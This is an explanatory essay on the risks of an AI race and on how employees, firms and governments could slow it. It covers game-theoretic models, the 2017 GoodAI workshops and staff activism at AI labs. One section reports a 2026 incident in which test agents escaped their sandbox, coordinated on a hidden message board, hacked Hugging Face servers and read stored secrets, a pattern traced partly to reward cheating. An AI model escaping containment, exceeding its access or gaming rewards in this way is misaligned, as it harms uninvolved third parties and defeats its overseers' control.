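# Who can reduce the risks of an AI race: individuals, groups, companies and public bodies

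## What an AI race is, what goes wrong in it and who has a stake

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be first to build or deploy the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some competitors expect the first AGI to bring a lasting lead, because it could help design a better successor, which could then help design another. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Competitors who expect such a lead see a month of safety testing as a month in which a rival could gain it.

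A race pitfall is a harm that the competition makes more likely, such as developers neglecting safety or breaking agreements with one another, or the winners keeping the benefits for a few. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, and finds no meaningful regulation of either.

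### The 2017 workshops and the prize round

GoodAI, a Prague company that researches general AI, discussed these harms at two workshops in 2017 with the AI Roadmap Institute, which it had founded to compare possible paths of AI development. Six participants met at GoodAI's head office on 29 May for the first workshop. According to *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), they considered how to keep general AI research from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy sooner.

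The group used roadmaps, charts in which points represent states of affairs and lines represent decisions by a company, a government or a rogue actor. One roadmap followed an imaginary company, C1, that builds the first AGI. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) gives a later version, in which C1's leaders fear the rivals close behind them, deploy the system before anyone has made sure it is safe, and lose control of it. On another branch, C1 keeps the technology to itself, and the outcome for everybody else depends on C1's intentions.

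The Prague participants repeatedly proposed cooperation as the remedy. They suggested that competitors start with matters of little commercial value, such as contact between safety researchers, and build trust from there. They also proposed a kind of helpline through which developers could get free and anonymous access to safety research without revealing their projects.

The second workshop took place in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. Its fourteen participants included people from AI companies, universities in Britain, Japan and China, and the magazine Scientific American. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership named two pitfalls. One is that stakeholders, including developers, ignore or underestimate safety procedures or agreements so that the technology can be used sooner. The other is that only a select few receive its benefits. The Prague question had left out distribution, which needs its own remedy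 because a company could test its system carefully, win without an accident and still keep the gains. Rosa and colleagues also pointed out that a race doesn't require bad motives. A developer that hurries to help humanity puts the same pressure on its rivals as one that hurries for profit.

The participants' working assumption for 2017 was a race toward better narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, in which companies took talent from one another. They expected a widely recognised winner-takes-all race later, possibly in 15 years. But as early as 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

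After Tokyo, GoodAI put the problem to the public. The race round of its General AI Challenge, a prize contest, ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. It drew 59 submissions and 194 registrants from 41 countries, according to Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*. The judges scored each entry for impact, feasibility, ethical integrity, novelty and acceptance, meaning how likely the actors concerned were to agree to the idea. They divided $15,000 among six entries. The winners in GoodAI's *Round results* focused on different actors. Ehrik Aldana wrote on international coordination, Gordon Worley on self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho on a guild of AI engineers. The judges found no submission that dealt with all the pitfalls.

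### Who has a stake

The Tokyo workshop ended with a call to build trust among individuals, groups, and private and public sector actors. All of these are stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect the race or be affected by it. Some stakeholders can only be affected. The participants included future generations, for example, who cannot influence decisions made today.

One exercise in Tokyo covered three questions about each key stakeholder: what its motives are, what levers it has, and what could give it an incentive to cooperate with the others. A lever is a means by which an actor can change what others in the race do, such as passing a law for a legislature or resigning for an engineer. Motives and incentives to cooperate are separate questions because a company can sincerely want safe AI and still have no reason to join an agreement that its strongest rival ignores. The following sections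 apply these three questions to each kind of actor.

Individuals, such as researchers, employees and voters, act in their own name. Organised groups, such as campaigns and scientific societies, act for their members or for a cause. Private firms include frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and the investors, suppliers and customers those developers depend on. Public bodies, from local regulators and courts to international organisations, hold legal authority or derive it from governments.

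Some actors fit two of these descriptions, and the best way to classify them is by the lever they are using. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. He was acting as an individual trying to persuade others, but Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators was an act of the company. Only someone in control of the company could have made that commitment.

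A state-backed firm sells products as other firms do, but a government may set its goals or fund it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, describes a rise in arrangements that merge public and private resources and fit neither category. If a state-backed firm's managers need the government's permission to agree to slow down, a rival that wants an agreement has to negotiate with that government.

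A non-profit evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts as an organised group because it has no competing product and no legal authority. Much of its work requires access that developers are free to refuse.

### The collective action problem

Competitors who all dislike the pitfalls of an AI race still don't slow down because they face what political scientists call a collective action problem, in which each member of a group does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. De Neufville and Baum (2021) say in their primer, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, that adequate safety measures for AI will require collective action.

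Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a model nearly ready for a market worth 100. Each can test for six months or release immediately. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one releases immediately, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each untested release also risks an accident that would hurt both companies, because customers would lose trust in the whole industry. Let the expected cost of each untested release be 10 to each company.

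| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A releases at once** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

Whatever B does, A gets 20 more by releasing at once than by testing first. If B tests, A gets 70 instead of 50, and if B does not, A gets 30 instead of 10. The same is true for B, so both companies release at once and get 30 each, although each would have got 50 if both had tested. The numbers are invented, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern among AI developers, in which all of them invest less in safety than they would prefer and their relative positions stay much the same.

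The result depends on the size of the danger. If each untested release reduced each company's payoff by 40 instead of 10, each would do better by testing, whatever the other did. Testing becomes the better choice once the reduction exceeds 30. Katja Grace made a related argument in a 2023 essay for Time: one side in a classic arms race can at least hope to win, but the winner of an AI race may be advanced AI itself, in which case rushing can be the losing move. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reason similarly about states in *The Manhattan Trap*. A government might race because it believes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this belief is right, the race raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

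Competitors may race even so, because they doubt the danger or because most of it would fall on somebody else. An accident with losses of 1,000 for the public and 10 for each company would not change any number in the table. The next section covers formal models of racing, which define such conditions more exactly.

### Avoiding a race or guiding it

Some participants in the Tokyo discussion questioned whether a race is bad at all. Rosa and colleagues record the view that competition focuses effort and lifts the best solutions, and that actors who compromise too much may end up with a result none of them wanted. Participants also worried that alarm in the media could lead to needlessly strict regulation. The organisers decided that they wanted to guide or manage the race rather than avoid it. They had announced the prize round as "AI Race Avoidance" but opened it as "Solving the AI Race".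 GoodAI was trying to build general AI, so it had something to lose from strict rules.

The disagreement continues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), whose contributors differ over whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the rapid race toward it. If the period before AGI is the more dangerous, speed has the advantage of shortening it. Sarah Kreps has argued that faster development could make relations between states more stable, while Miles Brundage has warned that unbridled competition invites disaster.

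The case for competition is strongest where developers bear the losses from their own failures, as firms usually do when a product is merely bad. It weakens as more of the harm falls on others, which is also when the two companies in the example release too early. The Tokyo participants sensibly suggested that a race is worth keeping only if coming second is acceptable. A competitor that can accept second place can stop to test.

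### How talk of a race can help to start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), who had both been in Tokyo, soon raised a different worry. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, they separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as a race, and warned that such talk can help to bring one about. A government that believes a rival is rushing to build AGI speeds up its own programme. The rival's officials notice, and then have a reason to speed up theirs.

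Ó hÉigeartaigh and several co-authors have since traced who in the United States tells the story of an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based largely on their work, gives many examples. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety testing, on the grounds that the bill would let China take the lead. Senator Ted Cruz similarly argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", in a statement quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

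China's own plans don't fit the story of a race to AGI well. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths toward it. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the new US AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

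The Shanghai remark comes closest to showing the mechanism at work, but only one person made it. The lobbying record shows that the story is useful to the people who tell it, but the story could still be true. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing AGI, though on far smaller budgets than their American rivals. The critique also applies much more to the contest between states than to the one between companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as accepting that a race to AGI exists, between companies mostly headquartered in the United States.

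### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 one of those companies, OpenAI, lost control of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) while testing their hacking ability. The agents got out of a test environment that should have cut them off from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR and Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, later identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and, inside OpenAI, could read 956 stored secrets (Axios,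 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

OpenAI was slow to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

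OpenAI traces the behaviour to four patterns in its models, including cheating for reward and persisting at seemingly impossible tasks. It does not list competitive haste among them, so the incident is weak evidence that racing causes accidents. It is better evidence that outside companies have a stake, because much of the damage fell on a company that had no part in the test. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Amodei cited the attack in the September essay, and the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call for a slower pace the same day.

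## Why developers race and what could make them slow down

Some heads of AI companies have said they would accept a slower race if their rivals slowed down too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said so at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when asked about a pause that every competitor would join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each firm would prefer to slow down only if the others did the same. In a September essay, Amodei warned that commercial incentives were creating a "race to the bottom", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

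Researchers have built formal models of this problem that reduce the competitors' choices and rewards to a few quantities. A reader can change one quantity and work out whether the competitors speed up or slow down. Because the inputs are invented, the results are a better guide to the direction of each quantity's effect than to the size of any real danger.

### How cutting safety helps a team to win

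*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI, which it assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

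A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth nothing, so the expected gain is 0.008. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point if that team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is 0.005. Each team is therefore better off cutting its safety.

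The gain from cutting safety shrinks as safety falls, because winning with an unsafe AI is worth less. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain equals the loss, and neither team wants to cut further. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither team would gain by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster at this point is 50%.

For any number of teams the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. With µ = 1, the formula gives these results:

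| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 50% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 80% |

Extra teams raise the danger because each one is less likely to win. With five teams, a team's own shortcut can cause a disaster only if that team wins, which happens a fifth of the time, but the shortcut improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams. Enmity between teams also raises the danger because it makes losing worse.

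A wider range of capability, µ, by contrast, lowers the risk, because differences in skill then usually decide the race and a shortcut rarely changes who wins. At full enmity, doubling µ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60% with five teams, and from 50% to zero with two.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that how much capability matters compared with risk-taking depends mostly on the technology, so people could do little about it except steer research toward approaches that reward risk-taking less. They saw more room to reduce enmity, by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. Teams could also merge, but having fewer teams is not always safer. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

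### A safety threshold that moves

Each team in this model chooses its safety level once, and one of them always builds the AI, so the model can't show what would lead a developer to wait. A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), followed in September. It models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible). A firm's capability, A, is the total of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability.

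The firms also face a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions. It rises at a constant speed, g, which is slower than a firm can race. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

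Until then, firm i earns profits at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where j is its rival. Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own capability, and β how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, one more unit of capability raises a firm's profits by about 65% and lowers its rival's by about 26%. If both firms gain a unit, the profits of both rise by about 22%, even though neither has gained on the other.

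The higher the discount rate, r, the less a firm cares about later profits. This example uses r = 0.25 and g = 0.5, with time in years, and both firms start at the safety threshold.

The firms could pace, meaning they advance together at the speed of the threshold. Their profits then grow at g(α − β) = 0.1 a year without any danger. That stream of profits is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1) = 6.67 times a firm's starting annual profit.

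If both firms race, their profits grow twice as fast, at 0.2 a year, but the frontier immediately rises above the threshold. If the hazard rate there is a constant λ, joint racing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.2 + λ). This equals the value of pacing when λ is 0.10, so both firms do better by racing at lower rates and by pacing at higher ones. For example, joint racing is worth 10 when λ is 0.05 and 4 when it is 0.20.

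### Whether one firm would break away

A comparison of joint pacing with joint racing shows which of the two both firms prefer. It doesn't settle whether one firm would defect, because a defector hopes to race while its rival paces. Suppose the hazard is 0.20 and each firm has to choose once and keep to its choice for ever. The first firm's payoffs are then:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
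| **Firm paces** | 6.67 | 2 |
| **Firm races** | 10 | 4 |

If firms could not react to each other, each would race whatever the other did, like the two companies with nearly finished models in the earlier example. But real firms can react. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind races until it has caught up, so a defector never gets the lasting lead that would be worth 10. If the defector keeps racing, its rival races too, and the defector ends up with about 4 instead of 6.67.

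Two cutoffs determine which behaviour can be an equilibrium. The lower one is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.10 in the example. Below it, a firm that races for ever gets at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does. That is more than it would get from pacing, so neither firm would keep a promise to pace permanently.

The upper cutoff is a hazard of (1 − g)α, or 0.25. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what, pacing for a year means giving up half a unit of capability, which costs the leader about 22% of its later profits. A hazard of 0.25 means about a 22% chance of disaster within the year, so the leader gains by pacing only if the hazard is above 0.25.

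This gives three regions. Below 0.10 racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.10 and 0.25 both are, and above 0.25 pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. (If the hazard rises with the distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.)

In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At a hazard of 0.20, the chance of disaster in the first year of a race is about 18%. Two firms that each expect the other to race will accept that chance, although both would be better off pacing. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei fit this region. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the argument that holding back is pointless because somebody else will build the technology anyway. That argument is correct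 below the lower cutoff, but above it both firms may hold back if each has good reason to expect the other to do so, even if the rewards stay the same.

### What moves the firms from one region to another

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less by staying at the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10. A hazard of 0.05, which previously allowed only racing, now also allows pacing, and a hazard of 0.20 rules out constant racing. But when the hazard rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety progresses almost as fast as firms can race.

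A higher hazard also gives developers more reason to slow down. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is at least consistent with this. After its agents behaved alarmingly, the company paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks, and its largest planned training run reportedly remained on hold in September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Such a short pause is little evidence of how long a company would hold back while its rivals continued.

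Safety work can encourage racing if it makes going beyond the threshold less dangerous. Suppose that better containment lowers the hazard from 0.20 to 0.05. In the example, two firms that might have paced without any danger will now race, at a risk of about 5% a year. Safety work that raises the threshold doesn't have this drawback.

More patient firms are more willing to pace if the hazard grows during a race, because they give more weight to the later years, when the danger is greater. Patience doesn't change the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, as in the example.

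A slowdown also becomes harder to sustain the longer the firms put it off. If two equally advanced firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. At a hazard of 0.20, the firms in the example prefer such a pause to a race only if it lasts about two years or less.

Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions, two cooperating firms can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The example meets those conditions at a hazard of 0.20. An arrangement that suits the firms may still be more dangerous than the public would like.

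### More than two competitors

Both cutoffs come from a race between two firms, but there are more than two frontier developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models any number of labs, each of which chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier brings profits forward and improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A disaster at any lab destroys them all, but each lab takes account of only part of the danger its own speed adds, which is a third when there are three labs.

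Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two racing labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three would put in 50%, and four or five would put in 95%. The chance of catastrophe would be 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. These calculations assume that each lab accounts for a smaller share of the total danger as more labs join. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated.

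*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a race with more firms is faster and more dangerous, because the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed. The agreement with Armstrong and colleagues is useful evidence because the three models differ in most other respects.

One lab's restraint reduces risk much less when it has more competitors. According to Gan, a rule that binds all three labs would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% and lengthen the dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. If only one lab slows to the same pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

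Models differ on how rivals react when one developer becomes more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or not. With four labs, the prize has to be worth more than eight times that amount. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

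Gan concludes that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to go slowly. This conclusion depends on assuming that each lab picks one research share and sticks to it, so rivals can't punish a broken pledge later. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threat of such punishment keeps the two firms cooperating. Similar reasoning applies to larger groups in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again. Once the danger is high enough, each firm can stop knowing that the others will see it and stop in turn, until every firm has stopped. This fails if firms can't see what their rivals are doing, a problem that a later section covers.

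### Who bears the disaster

In all these models, a disaster ruins every competitor, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. That assumption is plausible for a loss of control over AI, but less so for a smaller accident such as the attack on Hugging Face, an outside company.

Even a smaller accident could hurt the whole industry if the public or regulators turned against it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, includes a comment that developers will want to avoid the backlash from an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station. It also includes a suggestion that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it. Each firm would then have a direct financial stake in the others' accidents.

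The prospect of a shared disaster can also encourage racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a sufficiently crowded market, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that if other firms are going to race anyway, a catastrophe will hit a company whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. A firm's incentive to slow down therefore depends mainly on how much its own restraint reduces the danger. One of many firms in a crowded race changes the total danger very little, but a leader that slows down in Fudenberg and Koh's model lowers the frontier and sometimes the hazard too.

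If a disaster is survivable, firms may even hold back too much. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay its entry to learn from a rival's trials at the rival's expense. It also finds that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. Firms are most tempted to wait when the first to try something bears most of the losses from failure. This temptation gives little protection against a disaster that kills everyone, because no firm would be left to learn from it.

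### Motives other than profit

Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also gave some weight to the losses to society. Commentators disagree about whether the heads of AI companies do. When Amodei called for a slowdown, David Sacks and others questioned his motives, The Indian Express reports. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may support rules for everybody out of self-interest, because they relieve the pressure to keep up. A company's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence of public spirit, although the company may sincerely want the regulation.

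Enmity between developers also makes a race worse. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity covers any reason to dislike a rival's success, including a belief that the rival would use AI badly. A developer convinced that only its own team can be trusted has high enmity in this sense.

People also don't necessarily weigh risks as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

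The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players' behaviour did not differ significantly between 60% and 90%, although the researchers had expected them to behave more safely at 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The best predictor was the opponent's last move, with players more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

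The evidence that falling behind made players less careful is weaker than the title suggests. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not another, and the researchers had not planned these tests in advance. The participants were also individuals playing for small stakes. Each player's risk fell only on that player, while a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model harms both firms. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a high hazard alone to slow a race. They also suggest that people respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves, as the pacing equilibrium requires.

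### Where safety progress comes from

The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. In reality, developers do much of the safety research, which competes with capability research for staff and computing power. A firm that hurries can therefore slow the threshold's rise as well as push the frontier ahead of it.

Requiring labs to do more safety research helps less if nothing limits the race between them. In Gan's example, raising every lab's share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Some of the benefit is lost because the labs also raise their share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. Leaving nothing for customers is unrealistic, because Gan's model leaves out revenue from them and a real company would hesitate to turn them all away. With the same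 25% for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

A slowdown is useful only if safety research continues during it. When Gan removes all learning about safety from the model, slower development prolongs the time in which a dangerous system is in use, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. The threshold might rise more slowly during a pause if researchers need the newest AI systems to make progress, but a pause would also free computing power that they could use. The case for pacing depends a good deal on which effect is larger, and the models don't establish that.

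### Which actors can move which quantity

The quantities in these models correspond to things that different actors can influence. The modellers suggested some of the links in the table, such as mergers between teams or work on trust. Others are inferences from how the models work.

| Actor | Quantity | How the actor might move it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and employees | Speed of safety progress; weight of capability against safety | Work on safety; develop methods that reward shortcuts less |
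| Campaigns and scientific societies | Enmity; what a firm loses in a disaster | Bring rivals into contact; make a public backlash more likely |
| Independent evaluators | Time before a firm notices that a rival has sped up | Report on models before their release |
| Frontier developers | Their own speed; resources for safety; number of competitors | Pause; move computing power to safety; merge |
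| Investors | Patience | Accept later returns |
| Suppliers of chips and computing power | Top speed | Limit or delay what they sell |
| Customers | Reward for arriving first | Switch easily to a later or safer product |
| Legislatures, regulators and courts | Speed of all firms; each firm's share of the losses | Set common limits; make firms pay for harm |
| Governments acting together | Enmity between states; speed of safety progress | Build trust; fund shared research |

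In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limits on computing power always slow the race, but their effect on danger depends on the number of firms. Limits reduce the danger when there are many firms but can increase it when there are few, because firms then have less to spend on safety. The same economists find that a government can sometimes help by entering the race itself with a cautious project that leads private firms to be more careful.

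Some modest changes to the rewards could reduce the risk of catastrophe about as much as a limited rule. In Gan's three-lab example, that risk would fall from 75% to 49% if arriving early raised a lab's chance of winning the prize half as much. It would fall to 47% under a common rule that could delay the labs' arrival by no more than a year.

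## Researchers and employees

The models in the previous section treat each developer as a single decision-maker. A real developer depends on thousands of employees, some of whom would like it to slow down. They can leave, refuse a task, report a danger or speak out together.

### Why a few people can matter

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and companies compete hard for them. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company that values researchers so highly has a reason to listen when they threaten to leave.

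Employees can also see dangers before outsiders do. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Benton (2026) warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

Researchers' and employees' power to influence the race may not last. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If AI systems also take over most of the research, a company could lose many of its researchers without slowing down. Staff who want to influence the race therefore have a reason to act before recursive self-improvement is far advanced.

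### What holds them back

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which vest, or become the employee's own, only after a set time. At Anthropic the first shares vest after six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Shares also give employees a financial interest in the company's value. In September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly planning a stock market listing at close to $2 trillion, and OpenAI one at more than $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A listing could eventually help employees afford to leave, because they could sell their shares.

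Career concerns and contracts also discourage researchers from speaking out. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so a researcher known for public criticism has few other places to work. Confidentiality terms restrict what people can reveal, even after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no secrets.

Employees may also fear dismissal. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) includes the case and points out that almost nobody can prove whether such a firing is retaliation. That uncertainty alone may keep others quiet.

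### The argument that somebody else would do the work

Many researchers who worry about the race stay in it because they think leaving would do no good. Benton describes safety researchers as caught between continuing, and perhaps contributing to enormous harm, and stopping, in which case less conscientious people take their place. Written out in full, the argument for staying is:

- If a careful researcher leaves, the company will fill the post.
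- The replacement will be about as skilled, so the company will not slow down.
- The replacement will be less careful, so the work will become more dangerous.
- Leaving has no other benefit large enough to make up for this.
- A careful researcher therefore does more good by staying.

Companies can usually fill a post, but often by hiring from a competitor, which then has a vacancy. In a simple model from labour economics, when one researcher leaves the field, pay rises slightly, which draws some people in and leads companies to cut some posts. The whole field shrinks by d/(s + d) of a researcher, where a 1% rise in pay increases the supply of researchers by s% and reduces the number companies want by d%.

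In an invented example where d is 1, each departure shrinks the field by two-thirds of a researcher if s is 0.5, but by only a fifth of a researcher if s is 4. In practice, s is probably low in the short run because people with rare skills take years to train. A company also loses time when it replaces somebody who knows its systems. The claim that leaving changes nothing is therefore too strong for scarce researchers, though it becomes more plausible as AI systems do more of their work.

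The replacement may well be less careful, because people who would resign over safety are probably more cautious than the average applicant. How much this matters depends on the job. A safety researcher's judgement affects how well a company tests its models. Somebody who makes training runs more efficient may have little say over safety, so if they leave, the company loses skill but little caution. The argument for staying is therefore weakest for the people who do the most to speed up development.

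It also covers only one departure at a time. If a hundred researchers leave together, the company can't easily replace them, and a public departure may persuade others to follow. But people who stay can argue for caution from inside, which helps if managers listen.

Even a sound argument of this kind might not settle what a person ought to do. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. George knows that a more zealous chemist will take the job if he refuses. Williams objected that a morality concerned only with outcomes would require George to accept, without giving proper weight to his convictions. A researcher can likewise decline to build something dangerous without believing that refusing will prevent it from being built.

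Companies use the same argument about their rivals. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said staff there felt they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible. Employees of several companies can believe this about each other, but they can't all be right. Coxon told Axios there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such distrust counts as enmity and adds to the danger.

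### Staff pressure from 2018 to 2024

Google's employees had an early success in 2018. Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff it wouldn't renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

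The staff protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the programme continued with other contractors, including Palantir. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years, until the company dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025.

OpenAI's staff made a much stronger threat in November 2023. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was credible. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

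Staff who can overrule a reckless board can also overrule a cautious one. OpenAI's staff defeated the board's attempt to replace the chief executive, even though the board had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of investors' profits. The board had not given safety as its reason, so the dispute was not simply between caution and speed. The staff also had money at stake, because the crisis put a planned sale of employee shares in doubt.

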